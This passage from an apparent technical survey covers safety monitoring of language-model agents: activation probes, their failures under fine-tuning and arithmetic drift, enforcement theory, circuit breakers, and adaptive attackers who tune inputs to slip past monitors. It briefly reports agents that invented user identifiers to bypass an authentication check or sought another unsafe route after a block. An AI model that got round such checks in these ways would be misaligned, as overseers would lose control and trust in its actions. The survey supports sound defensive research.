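In the main table from Kramár and colleagues, Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%) both have a lower weighted error than every probe, which contradicts a passage where they describe one probe as outperforming all the language models. The argument for probes is their low cost, since the rolling probe came close to Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the price. Combining the two, with Flash run on only 8% of the prompts, gave a lower error than either alone, although the error bars are wide and overlap.

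### Monitoring an answer as the model writes it

The Gemini probes classify a prompt before the model answers it, so they cannot catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group's AI Security Lab, describes a probe that scores the answer during generation. At each new token, a small attention network reads activations from a shallow, a middle and a deep layer. It then updates its scores for the type of request, the safety of the answer and the likelihood that it contains made-up facts.

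Most training data labels whole answers, not individual tokens. If 50 harmful tokens follow 200 harmless ones, labelling all 250 as unsafe would teach the probe to flag harmless text. SingProbe's training therefore gives more weight to the tokens that currently score highest. These tend to be the harmful tokens in an unsafe answer and are potential false alarms in a safe one, where training pushes their scores down. Early in training, when the scores barely differ, all tokens get similar weight so that chance differences don't steer the training.

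The team tested the probe on Ling-3.0-flash, one of Ant Group's language models, mostly with finished texts:

- **Whole answers.** Its average F1 over eight test sets was 0.873, against 0.860 for the best separate safety model. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.
- **Locating the harm.** Its token-level AUROC averaged 0.948, against 0.899 for the best separate model. SingProbe's own training method explains little of this lead, because a copy of an earlier Anthropic method, trained on the same data and activations, also reached 0.948.
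- **False alarms.** It flagged 0.01% of the answers to ordinary questions, mostly in mathematics, programming and science. Few of these come anywhere near a safety topic, so the rate on borderline subjects is probably higher.
- **Speed.** It added less than 0.5% to the time between tokens.

The results were weaker when the model wrote its own answers. F1 fell to 0.645, still the best of the four detectors compared. On a smaller version of the model, it was 0.473, the worst of the four. Unsafe answers were rare in this test, so a few false alarms can lower F1 a lot. The new answers had no labels, so the team used the majority vote of the other three detectors as the truth. The test therefore measures agreement among detectors as much as correctness.

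SingProbe can also give some warning before anything harmful appears. In one test, the model continued each of 500 harmless answer openings eight times. A separate safety model classified about 2% of the continuations as unsafe for the openings SingProbe had scored lowest, and 43% for those it had scored highest. A monitor that returned *violated* for the highest-scoring openings would still be wrong more often than right, because most of their continuations were safe.

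### Inputs from an unfamiliar source

A sound monitor has to account for every reachable state. The Gemini probes' failure on long prompts shows that a probe can fail when its training set omits a whole kind of input. Such an omission can be much less obvious than a difference in length.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examined classifiers that detect malicious prompts. Researchers usually test such a classifier on held-out examples from the same datasets they used for training. Tested this way, a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.997. When the test examples came from a dataset the probe had not been trained on, its AUROC was 0.912. This means that, given one harmful and one harmless prompt, the probe scored the harmless one as more likely to be malicious 8.8% of the time, up from 0.3%.

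*Latent Undertow* (2026) repeated this test with 29 datasets, training on 28 and testing on the one left out each time. AUROC could be calculated within a single dataset for only the seven that contained both harmful and harmless prompts. The best design averaged 0.918 on those seven, compared with 0.998 on sources seen in training.

The cause of the gap is not settled. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes with over 98% accuracy had learned trigger words and instruction patterns instead of harmful intent. But it also notes that *When Benchmarks Lie* found that features specific to each dataset did not account for the gap.

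As a repair, *Prompted to Discriminate* proposes adding an instruction that asks the model to classify the input, then probing the resulting activations. This made harmful and harmless inputs easier to separate across datasets, even when the labels in the instruction had no meaning. The paper aims to improve ranking and does not claim to close the gap. Processing the added instruction also takes extra computation. Kramár and colleagues recommend combining a suitable design with varied training data, which narrows the gap for the kinds of input that engineers think to include.

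### Fine-tuning and quantisation

A proof about a probe also requires fixed weights, and developers change weights often. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how much this matters in practice. Duan trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations or personal information, or to separate unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe.

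Duan then updated the models in twelve ways, left the probes unchanged and measured their AUROC again. Some updates quantised a model, which means rounding its numbers so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. Others fine-tuned a model with LoRA, which trains only small additions to the weights, or with QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantised model.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes left below 0.70 |
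|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three families | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1% to 3% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Quantisation would invalidate a proof just as fine-tuning would, but its practical effect is much milder. Duan suggests that this is because quantisation, unlike fine-tuning, is designed to preserve the model's outputs, which also keeps the activations nearly the same.

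The losses also depended on the probe's task. Across all the updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of those that separated unsafe requests from safe ones. A probe for R1, the ban on sending customer records to outside addresses, would have to recognise personal information, so the office agent's company has particular reason to worry about fine-tuning.

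Fine-tuning usually moves the relevant information without destroying it. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. The operator runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that maps each new activation x′ close to the old one. The old probe then scores the mapped activation:

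s = w·(Ax′) + b

Of the 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and this repaired all of them. Duan's standard was lenient, since a case counted as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. For personal information, however, the average AUROC returned to about its original level of 0.855.

### A threshold that no longer fits

A probe's false alarm rate can rise sharply while its AUROC stays the same. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. An update then adds 1.3 to every score, harmful or harmless. The AUROC doesn't change because the ranking doesn't, but the threshold is now only 1.03 standard deviations above the harmless mean and flags 15% of harmless prompts.

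Shire and Kim found a real case with almost exactly these numbers. They set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced each model with a later public version without changing the probe or threshold. When the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by less than 0.006. At one middle layer, the probe flagged 48% of prompts that only sound harmful, up from 5%.

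The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 cases. In another case, between two instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, it fell to about a twentieth of its original value, which an operator who saw only the number of alarms might mistake for an improvement. The probe's detection rate also fell, from 74% to 37%, although its AUROC hardly changed.

Eight of the ten increases came from the first group of nine cases, in most of which an instruction-tuned model replaced a base model and both received raw text. In the second group, where nearly all the models received text in their usual chat format, the rate doubled or halved in three of nine cases. The second group is probably closer to what an operator would see, though Shire and Kim warn that the groups differ in several ways at once.

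Fine-tuning a model for safety can also raise a probe's false alarm rate above the target used to set its threshold. After 25 training steps on safety data, the rate at the worst-affected layer was 21 times the target, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on general instructions. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side that the probe treats as harmful. This explanation remains a guess because they trained only one model, once on each dataset.

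An operator can detect the problem with little effort by keeping the harmless prompts that set the threshold, running them through the updated model and counting how many now exceed it. Shire and Kim tested this check on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. It flagged 94% of the combinations in which the false alarm rate had doubled or halved, and 11% of the others. A check for falling AUROC flagged only 2% of the combinations in which the rate had doubled or halved.

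Setting a new threshold on 1,000 of these prompts brought the average false alarm rate back to between 0.98% and 1.02%, provided no attacker could tamper with the prompts. A new threshold doesn't necessarily restore detection. The probe on Mistral's base model caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% after it, with the new threshold.

A probe fixed with Duan's repair still needs a new threshold. Shire and Kim mapped the new activations back to the old ones in 27 cases and kept the old threshold. The false alarm rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with one kind of map and in 13 with another.

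The two studies disagree about how much fine-tuning harms the ranking. Under LoRA, the median AUROC fell by about 0.009 for Shire and Kim and 0.037 for Duan. Shire and Kim can't explain the difference, but it may be partly because Duan used the last token, whereas they averaged over tokens. When Shire and Kim tried the last token, one update lowered AUROC by 0.048, far more than in any of their 18 main cases.

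### Arithmetic that varies between servers

A computer may produce different activations from the same weights and input. It rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Graphics processors often change the order depending on the batch size, which is the number of requests they process together.

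Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how often probes' verdicts change when a model runs with a different batch size or number format. The study used three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. Between two set-ups, 0.076% of verdicts changed when the probes read the end of the prompt, and 2.8% changed when they read the twentieth token of the model's output.

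Most of the increase came from changes in the text. When two possible next tokens are nearly tied, rounding can change which one the model picks, and the text that follows then differs too. In a common 16-bit format, changing only the batch size produced different tokens by position 20 in a quarter of the examples. 12.9% of the probes' verdicts changed where the recorded tokens differed, compared with 0.15% where they matched.

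A changed verdict clearly breaks the requirement of fixed arithmetic only when the text is the same in both runs. If the texts differ, the probe has evaluated two different runs, and both verdicts may be right. An auditor who replays a conversation to investigate an alarm can still run into trouble if the replay produces a different conversation. Most of these changes don't show up in accuracy because errors in one direction offset errors in the other. At token 20, accuracy moved by only 0.3 percentage points.

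Khatri recommends either using software that gives the same result for every batch size or running the finished text through the model again in a fixed set-up before probing it, but tested neither. In the experiments, changing only the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts when the models ran with 32-bit numbers, though the two larger models then needed a bigger graphics processor. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive to batch size than the probes tested, because safety probes work on harder cases with strict limits on false alarms.

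One set-up failed completely because Gemma-3-4B's activations overflowed a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. At three of the four recorded layers, every value became "not a number" (NaN). In standard computer arithmetic, the test "is this score above the threshold?" is always false for a NaN score, so an ordinary probe would never raise an alarm. The software has to detect the overflow and stop.

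### What a good test score supports

A high score on held-out data shows that the activations contain a usable signal. Gao argues that claims beyond this need more evidence. A developer who claims that a probe improves on reading the text has to compare it with a text monitor that had the same information at the same moment. Showing that the alarms are fit for use also requires a threshold fixed in advance, enough test cases, and evidence that the deployed agent's work resembles the calibration data. Gao tested monitors in four settings, and none of them met this last standard.

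Test scores are a good basis for choosing between monitors. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and repeatedly resampled the results. The rolling probe beat both linear probes in every sample. Another design was found by AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model writes and improves programs. The rolling probe beat that design only 51% of the time, so these results are not a reason to prefer either design.

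Which monitor misses fewer attacks can depend on the traffic. The ordinary attention probe missed 10.0% of short attacks, compared with 11.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small text-reading model, but it missed 87.9% of long attacks, compared with 55.4% for Flash-Lite.

A score also estimates the probe's performance on similar traffic, and the margin of error depends on the number of test cases. The false alarm rates on multi-turn conversations in the Gemini study are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the set contained only 61 harmless conversations. If so, the rolling probe's 11.5% is seven false alarms, and the true rate for such conversations could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 22%. These conversations were also synthetic, so the rate for real users may fall outside that range.

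## Stopping or altering the model: halting rules and circuit breakers

A probe's alarm prevents a leak by email only if something acts on it before the email is sent. Runtime verification ends with the verdict. Research on enforcement, which developed alongside it in computer security, studies which violations a mechanism can prevent by intervening in a running system. An operator can add a rule that halts the model when a probe fires. A developer can instead retrain the model so that the internal states behind harmful text no longer produce it, a method called a circuit breaker.

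### What a mechanism that watches and halts can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms that see each step of a program just before the program takes it, and terminate the program if the step would break a policy. Schneider proved that they can enforce only safety properties. The proof rests on three limits of such a mechanism:

1. It sees one run at a time, so each run must satisfy or violate the policy on its own. This excludes R3, which compares the agent's work with and without signs of a test.
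2. It can't see the future. The program might stop at any moment, so the mechanism must reject a prefix that breaks the policy, even if a later step could have repaired it. In an enforceable policy, no continuation of a rejected prefix may count as compliant.
3. It can reject a run only after finitely many steps, so every violating run must have a prefix that already breaks the policy.

The second and third limits together mean that every violating run has a bad prefix, so the policy is a safety property, like R1 and unlike R2.

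Schneider describes the mechanism as a security automaton that runs in tandem with the program. One example forbids sending messages after reading a file. When the program reads a file, the automaton moves to a second state that has no transition for sending, so the mechanism terminates the program if it then tries to send a message. The stricter version of R1, which bans outside email once the agent has opened a customer record, has the same structure.

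A mechanism can enforce a safety property only if it can control the program and observe all of its relevant steps, so not every safety property is enforceable. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden. If the office agent can run shell commands, a mechanism that monitors only the email tool does not enforce R1.

### Holding actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, set two requirements for enforcement. Soundness means that all observable behavior obeys the policy, and transparency means that runs which already obey it keep their meaning. "Sound" has a different meaning here than it does for monitors. A sound enforcer lets no violation through, a property called completeness in a monitor. Transparency rules out interference caused by false alarms.

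Besides monitors that halt a program, Ligatti and colleagues study edit automata, which can suppress an action the program attempts or insert one it did not. An edit automaton can therefore withhold actions, let the program continue as if they had happened, and release them later. For example, a policy might require any run that does anything to eventually perform an audit. This isn't a safety property, because the audit can always come later. An edit automaton can enforce it by withholding every action until the program attempts the audit, then releasing them all together. If the program never attempts the audit, no actions are released, and the resulting empty run complies with the policy.

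This technique works for renewal properties, in which an infinite run complies exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do. A program must also be able to check whether a finite run complies, and the empty run must comply. All safety properties and some liveness properties are renewal properties.

R2 qualifies only if the agent handles one request at a time. The automaton can then withhold the agent's acceptance until the answer is ready and release both together. This doesn't make the agent answer, and if no answer comes, the customer never hears that the agent accepted the request. When requests overlap, a busy agent may answer each one but always have another open. Its run satisfies R2, but no prefix that includes the first request has every request answered, so an automaton that waits until all requests are answered would wait forever.

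Pretending that an action has happened is also difficult with tools. Ligatti and colleagues note that a mechanism can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide not to have sent it. Ligatti and Reddy point out that edit automata are defined for programs that never wait for the result of an action, whereas a tool-using agent usually needs one result before it chooses its next step. Their alternative, the mandatory results automaton, must respond to each action before it receives the next, but it can alter results as well as actions. In one example, it removes hidden files from a directory listing before the program sees it. The office agent's company could similarly remove customer records the agent doesn't need from its search results.

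*Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) shows that such mechanisms enforce all safety policies and some liveness policies. For language model agents, however, *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that a gate that must allow, block or replace each tool call before it takes effect can enforce only safety properties. Suppose a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may have stopped an agent that was about to confirm. The two results are compatible because policies in Reddy's model can also require the mechanism itself to respond, for example by returning a filtered list.

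### Preventable and merely observable actions

Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, divide actions into those a mechanism can prevent, which they call controllable, and those it can only observe. A clock tick is observable, since no software can stop time. They compare two policies:

- After a failed login, nobody may log in for three time units. This is enforceable, because the mechanism observes the failure and the ticks, and can prevent the next login.
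- The system must deliver within three time units of a request. This is a safety property but isn't enforceable, because the violation happens at a tick.

Under their theorem, a policy is enforceable if and only if the empty run complies, a program can decide which prefixes still have a compliant continuation, and every violating run, finished or not, has a bad prefix that ends in a controllable action. R2 with a deadline in minutes fails the last condition. A monitor can report the missed deadline, but no halting mechanism can prevent it. If the deadline is measured in the agent's steps, halting the agent in time prevents the violation, as Schneider observed of a similar policy, but the customer still gets no answer.

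For R1, everything depends on when the probe fires:

| Time of the alarm | Status of R1 | Effect of halting |
|---|---|---|
| While the agent is writing the email | Not yet violated, and the agent may still change the text | Prevents a possible leak |
| After the agent completes the call, while the software holds it | Not yet violated, but executing a leaking call would violate it | Prevents the leak |
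| After the software has executed the call | Already violated if the email contained a record | Prevents only further leaks |

Sending is controllable in the first two cases but only observable in the third. A company that runs its probe over the day's logs each evening therefore cannot enforce R1, however accurate the probe is. It can enforce the weaker rule that the agent sends nothing more after an alarm.

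The second row is the best place for a strict guarantee because the software can inspect the finished call and its address. A probe that fires earlier saves computation and can stop harmful text that a user would read as the model writes it. But its alarm is a prediction, and halting the model makes it impossible to see whether the prediction was right.

### Errors that a halting rule inherits

If the software holds every tool call until the probe has finished, it can perfectly enforce the rule "no tool call executes after an alarm". This rule is a safety property of the alarms, and it matches R1 only as far as the probe is correct. The software still sends the record if the probe misses a leak, and it ends a harmless run if the probe fires on a harmless email. In Ligatti and colleagues' terms, the halting rule is sound for R1 only if an alarm precedes every leak, and transparent only if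 no harmless run triggers one.

Ray makes the same point about fallible judges in general. One of Ray's example policies, which is almost the same as R1, relies on an imperfect classifier to recognise personal information in emails. For a given decision, the available information determines the lowest possible rate of false blocks at each miss rate, and no wrapper or combination of rules that uses the same information can do better. Adding a halting mechanism to a probe changes the consequences of its errors but not how often it makes them.

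A gate with a statistical guarantee may also block too many ordinary instructions to be useful. Ray had 23 language models and guardrails score 35 malicious and 97 ordinary instructions, and calibrated each threshold on half of the data. When the allowed miss rate was 5%, every gate blocked everything. This was inevitable because a 5% limit requires at least 19 malicious examples for calibration, and half of 35 is fewer. When the allowed miss rate was 10%, the gate based on Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the malicious instructions but blocked 78% of the ordinary ones.

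### What an agent does after a block

Many systems block the offending call and let the agent continue. This is gentler than ending the run, but it gives the agent another chance. Suppose a probe misses 5% of leaking emails, independently each time, and planted instructions keep the agent trying. If the software ends the run at the first alarm, the leak succeeds only if the probe misses the first attempt, which has a probability of 5%. If the software merely blocks the call, the probability that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is

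1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Some agents look for another route when blocked. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes models that invented user identifiers to get past an authentication check, and models that found another unsafe path after a block. Scores from runs without a gate can't show how an agent will respond to a block. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically until something blocks them, after which one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation.

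Ray also ran an agent based on a 7-billion-parameter model on 949 AgentDojo episodes, with and without a gate:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The 3-billion-parameter judge prevented most attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. The other judge's improvement could be due to chance. In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the smaller judge's gate, and five succeeded only with it. Ray takes these five as proof that blocking changes what the agent does next. That is probably right, but random variation between reruns could also produce a few such cases.

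Exact rules can also block legitimate actions. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into a gate that checks each tool call in microseconds. The gate uses only facts from real tool results and users' messages, never the model's own claims, so an agent can't satisfy a rule by asserting that it has done so. But an early version turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication. Because the gate enforced this rule correctly, no conversation could proceed.

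*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of stranded agents by having the agent write a plan first. The system formally verifies the plan against the specifications before any tool runs. If the system blocks an unsafe action during execution, the plan guides the agent. Across several benchmarks, agents using the system completed on average 1.7 times as many tasks as with the best alternatives, without violating any policy specification.

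### How a circuit breaker works

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but the trained model can still produce the harmful answer, so an attacker who gets past the refusal obtains it. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) addresses this weakness with representation rerouting, which targets the internal states that the model passes through while producing the answer.

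Training uses two sets of text. The Circuit Breaker Set contains harmful requests and answers, which the researchers generated with an uncensored model. If the model to be protected already refuses well, they delete the requests and keep the answers, so that the text evokes the model's internal states for harmful writing rather than for refusal. The Retain Set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound harmful. For Llama-3, it also contains refusals, which training should preserve.

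Training then works as follows:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model, and add small trainable LoRA adapters to layers 0 to 20 of another copy.
2. Run examples from both sets through both copies, and record the activations at layers 10 and 20. Call the original activation h and the new one h′.
3. On the Circuit Breaker Set, compute the rerouting loss, which is the cosine of the angle between the two activations, or zero if the cosine is negative:

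   L_s = max(0, h·h′ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖))

4. On the Retain Set, compute the retention loss, which is the distance between the two activations:

   L_r = ‖h − h′‖

5. Adjust the adapters to reduce c_s L_s + c_r L_r. At step t of T, the weights are c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T, where α is a constant. Rerouting has all the weight at the start, and the two losses have equal weight at the end.

For example, let h = (3, 4). If the new activation is also (3, 4), the cosine is 1 and so is the rerouting loss. If it is (4, −3), the two are at right angles and the loss is 0. Turning the activation further, to (−3, −4), leaves the loss at 0, its minimum. If h came from the Retain Set instead, moving it to (3, 5) would give a loss of 1.

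Zou and colleagues trained for 150 steps, which took 20 minutes on one graphics processor. They then examined Llama-3-8B's activations on a text that already contained the opening of a harmful answer. At layer 5 the activations barely differed from the original model's, but from layer 10 onwards their direction changed sharply, even before the model had generated any tokens. The activation vectors often became much longer too, although neither loss on the harmful texts requires this. The layers after 20 keep their old weights but now receive vectors unlike those that used to carry the harmful content. This is intended to make the model refuse or produce incoherent text.

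### The results reported in 2024

The main tests used HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests and attacks. The figures below are the percentages of requests that the model complied with. GCG uses the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens that stops it from refusing. In PAIR, another language model keeps rewriting the request. Prefilling means writing the start of the answer for the model. The embedding attack optimises input vectors directly, and these don't have to match real tokens.

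| Attack | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, adversarially trained | Mistral-7B, circuit breaker | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Embedding | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Average of all ten settings | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

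The adversarially trained model was trained against GCG and resisted it better than the circuit breaker did, but it was much weaker against most other attacks. The circuit breakers were not trained against any of these attacks. They lowered scores on general ability tests by less than 1%. The refusal rate on 500 harmless real requests rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama.

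To test agents, Zou and colleagues wrote 100 requests for harmful tool calls, such as emailing someone a fake notice of a lottery win. A circuit breaker whose training also included tool calls cut Llama's compliance from 58% to 8%. When the tester forced the model to begin its answer with the tool's name, the circuit breaker cut compliance from 82% to 14%.

Zou and colleagues claimed in 2024 that circuit breakers are "attack-agnostic" because the internal states that produce a harmful answer don't depend on how the attacker elicited it. Later attacks tested this claim. The original evaluation was limited because it focused on single exchanges and on content that a model should never produce. Circuit breakers worked best on the category of harm they were trained on, and training on a narrow category such as cybercrime carried over to other categories less well than training on a broader one.

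R1 fits this method poorly because emailing a customer record to a colleague is harmless, but emailing the same record to a stranger is a violation. The company would have to put the first email in the Retain Set and the second in the Circuit Breaker Set, and hope that training separates states that differ mainly in the address.

### Rerouting compared with probing and halting

Zou and colleagues also used the two data sets to train two probes, one linear and the other a small neural network. If either probe flagged any token of an answer, the software stopped the model and replaced the answer with a refusal. The researchers set the thresholds so that the software refused harmless requests about as often as the circuit breaker did. The table gives average compliance, in per cent, over five settings: no attack, manual attacks, GCG, the embedding attack and TAP-T, which uses prompts developed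 against other models.

| Model | No added defence | Linear probe | Neural network probe | Circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 80.4 | 17.2 | 14.3 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.6 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 3.1 |

(For Mistral, the paper prints averages of 80.6 and 19.0 in the first two columns, but its own figures for the five settings give 80.4 and 17.2.)

The circuit breaker did best on average, but a probe achieved most of the same improvement over the undefended model. On Mistral, the neural network probe beat the circuit breaker against manual and embedding attacks. The comparison somewhat favoured the probes, because the attackers did not know about them or optimise against them, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge. But they tried only one layer per model for the probes, so a better design might have narrowed the gap.

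The two methods also fail differently. A halting rule leaves a record of its alarm, and the software can show the user a clear message. A circuit breaker may leave an agent producing garbled text halfway through a task, with no explanation for the operator. Zou and colleagues suggest adding a probe that detects when the circuit breaker activates, so that the software can stop the model and explain the refusal.

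### Is a circuit breaker a monitor?

In runtime verification, a monitor maps each prefix of a run to a verdict of *violated*, *satisfied* or *inconclusive* on a specified property. A circuit breaker is not a monitor in this sense, because it changes the probabilities of different runs and the altered model still outputs tokens, not verdicts. It also uses harmful examples in place of a specification. Soundness and completeness are properties of verdicts, so they don't apply to circuit breakers. They do apply to the additional probe that Zou and colleagues suggest, which is an ordinary activation monitor.

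A circuit breaker is closer to program rewriting, in which a tool modifies a program before it runs. Schneider's theorem does not cover such tools, and they can enforce some policies that no monitor can. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, give the example of a secret file, where a program complies if it behaves exactly as it would if the file did not exist. Checking this means comparing runs, which a monitor of one run can't do. A rewriter can change the program so that directory listings leave the file out, without checking whether the program already complies. A program that would have ignored the file behaves as before.

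For a rewriter R to enforce a policy P, Hamlen and colleagues require two things of every program M:

- The rewritten program R(M) satisfies P.
- If M already satisfied P, then R(M) is equivalent to M.

### What a proof of enforcement would need

To show that a circuit breaker enforces R1, a developer would first have to specify R1 without referring to the training examples. The developer would then have to prove Hamlen and colleagues' first condition, that no possible run of the retrained model leaks a record.

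If the software samples from all tokens, retraining alone cannot achieve this, because in exact arithmetic the softmax still gives every token some probability. The retrained model can still write any finite text that the original could, though perhaps only once in a trillion runs. The set of possible runs therefore stays the same, and R1 is a requirement on that set. The software can avoid this problem by always choosing the most probable token or by discarding improbable ones. The proof must then show that no prompt leads to a leak.

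A low rerouting loss does not rule out harmful answers from the altered model. The loss covers only the training texts, and even a loss of zero on every harmful text would not be enough. For example, rotating (x, y) into (−y, x) makes the loss zero because it places every vector at right angles to its old position. The rotation loses no information, so the unchanged later layers may still turn the rotated vectors into a harmful answer, depending on their weights. A proof therefore has to include those layers and the choice of tokens.

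The second condition is too weak because it protects only programs that already comply. The original model doesn't comply, since it can leak, so a rewriter could replace it with a program that prints nothing and still meet both conditions. Ligatti and colleagues' transparency is a better standard because it protects each compliant run. To meet it, a developer would have to define when two replies are equivalent and prove that harmless requests still receive equivalent replies. The retention loss encourages equivalent replies on the Retain Set, and the ability tests measure this on average.

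A weaker theorem could still be valuable, such as one stating that for every prompt up to a given length, including those an attacker chooses, the retrained model leaks a record with a probability of at most one in a million. This would allow for random sampling of the model's output. The 2024 results don't establish such a bound, because they measure average compliance on a fixed list of requests and attacks, while the theorem would have to cover the worst possible prompt.

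## Attackers who adapt to the monitor

A guarantee about the worst possible prompt matters because some people will look for that prompt. Suppose an attacker wants the office agent to send out a customer record, which would break R1, and a probe checks every outgoing email. The attacker needs a message that makes the agent leak the record while keeping the probe's score below its threshold. A high detection rate on recorded attacks is weak evidence that no such message exists.

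### What the attacker knows and may query

In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) call an attack adaptive if the attacker uses the score or verdict from some version of the monitor to create or select the attack. Someone who only keeps trying until the model stops refusing has adapted to the model but not to the monitor. The attacker need not consult the deployed version. If a company uses a safety classifier that anyone can download, an attacker can practise on an identical copy without the company seeing the failed attempts.

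| Attacker | Knowledge of the monitor | Access to the deployed monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Non-adaptive | Makes no use of any | None |
| No-box | Knows the method and can build a similar monitor | None |
| Black-box | Knows the method | Can submit inputs and see scores or verdicts |
| White-box | Knows everything, including weights, threshold and any key | Can compute every verdict |

The operator's response can move an attacker to a lower row of this table. If the software visibly stops the agent whenever the probe fires, anyone who can watch the agent learns whether each attempt triggered the probe. A monitor that only writes to a log doesn't reveal this, but by the time somebody reads the log, the record has already left the system.

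Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) warn in *False Floors* that a result against one kind of attacker does not transfer to another. They measured how often models showed in their text that they had recognised instructions planted in a tool result. An attacker who knew which model it faced lowered this rate by 19.6 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Bhatti and Vaddina then estimated the effect on a system that hands the task to another model whenever the first one recognises an attack. The estimated harm rose or fell depending on which model took over, so a drop in detection alone does not show how much damage an attack does.

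### One miss is enough

Suppose a monitor detects 99.9% of violations and an attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts. The probability of at least one miss is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

After 3,000 attempts it is 95%. To keep it below 1% over 1,000 attempts, the monitor would have to detect about 99.999% of violations.

Even this calculation overstates the monitor's reliability, because it treats the attempts as random draws. Let d(x) be the probability that the monitor detects a violation caused by input x. A test measures the average of d(x) over the inputs in the test set. But the attacker chooses x, so only the minimum of d(x) limits what the attacker can achieve, and the minimum can be 0 even when the average is 0.999. If the monitor catches 999 of the 1,000 kinds of leaking email in a test set, an attacker who discovers the remaining kind can use it every time.

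If a provider closes an account at the first alarm, an attacker with one account succeeds only if the monitor misses the first violation, which has a probability of 0.1% in the example. Aremu and colleagues score attacks by this rule. It suits R1 less well than it suits a provider that knows its customers, because a stranger can always write to the agent from a new address.

A proof that covers every run also covers the runs that an attacker picks. Moon and Varshney's verified software therefore keeps its guarantee even if the attacker has read the source code, as long as every effect still passes through that software. A calibrated detection rate is not guaranteed against attackers, because they break the exchangeability it requires. An attacker who only wants to evade the monitor does not weaken the matching bound on false alarms, because that bound concerns harmless runs, which the attacker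 does not influence.

### A classifier that may abstain

One way to get correct answers on inputs that an attacker has chosen is to let the classifier decline to answer. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture by the computer scientist Greg Gluch, describe a defence of this kind by Goldwasser and colleagues:

1. Fix a set of candidate rules for telling violations from harmless inputs, and assume that the true rule is among them.
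2. Collect labelled examples.
3. For each new input, look for two candidate rules that fit all the examples but disagree about this input.
4. If such a pair exists, abstain. Otherwise, give the answer on which all the fitting rules agree.

Every answer the classifier gives is correct, even on inputs an attacker chose, because the true rule is among the rules that must agree before it answers. For example, suppose an input is a violation exactly when its score exceeds some unknown cutoff. If the harmless examples score up to 2 and the violating ones score 3 or more, the classifier labels inputs at or below 2 harmless, labels inputs at or above 3 violations, and abstains in between. An attacker who knows all this can make it abstain but can't make it answer wrongly. In runtime verification terms, the classifier is sound on every input and returns *inconclusive* when it abstains.

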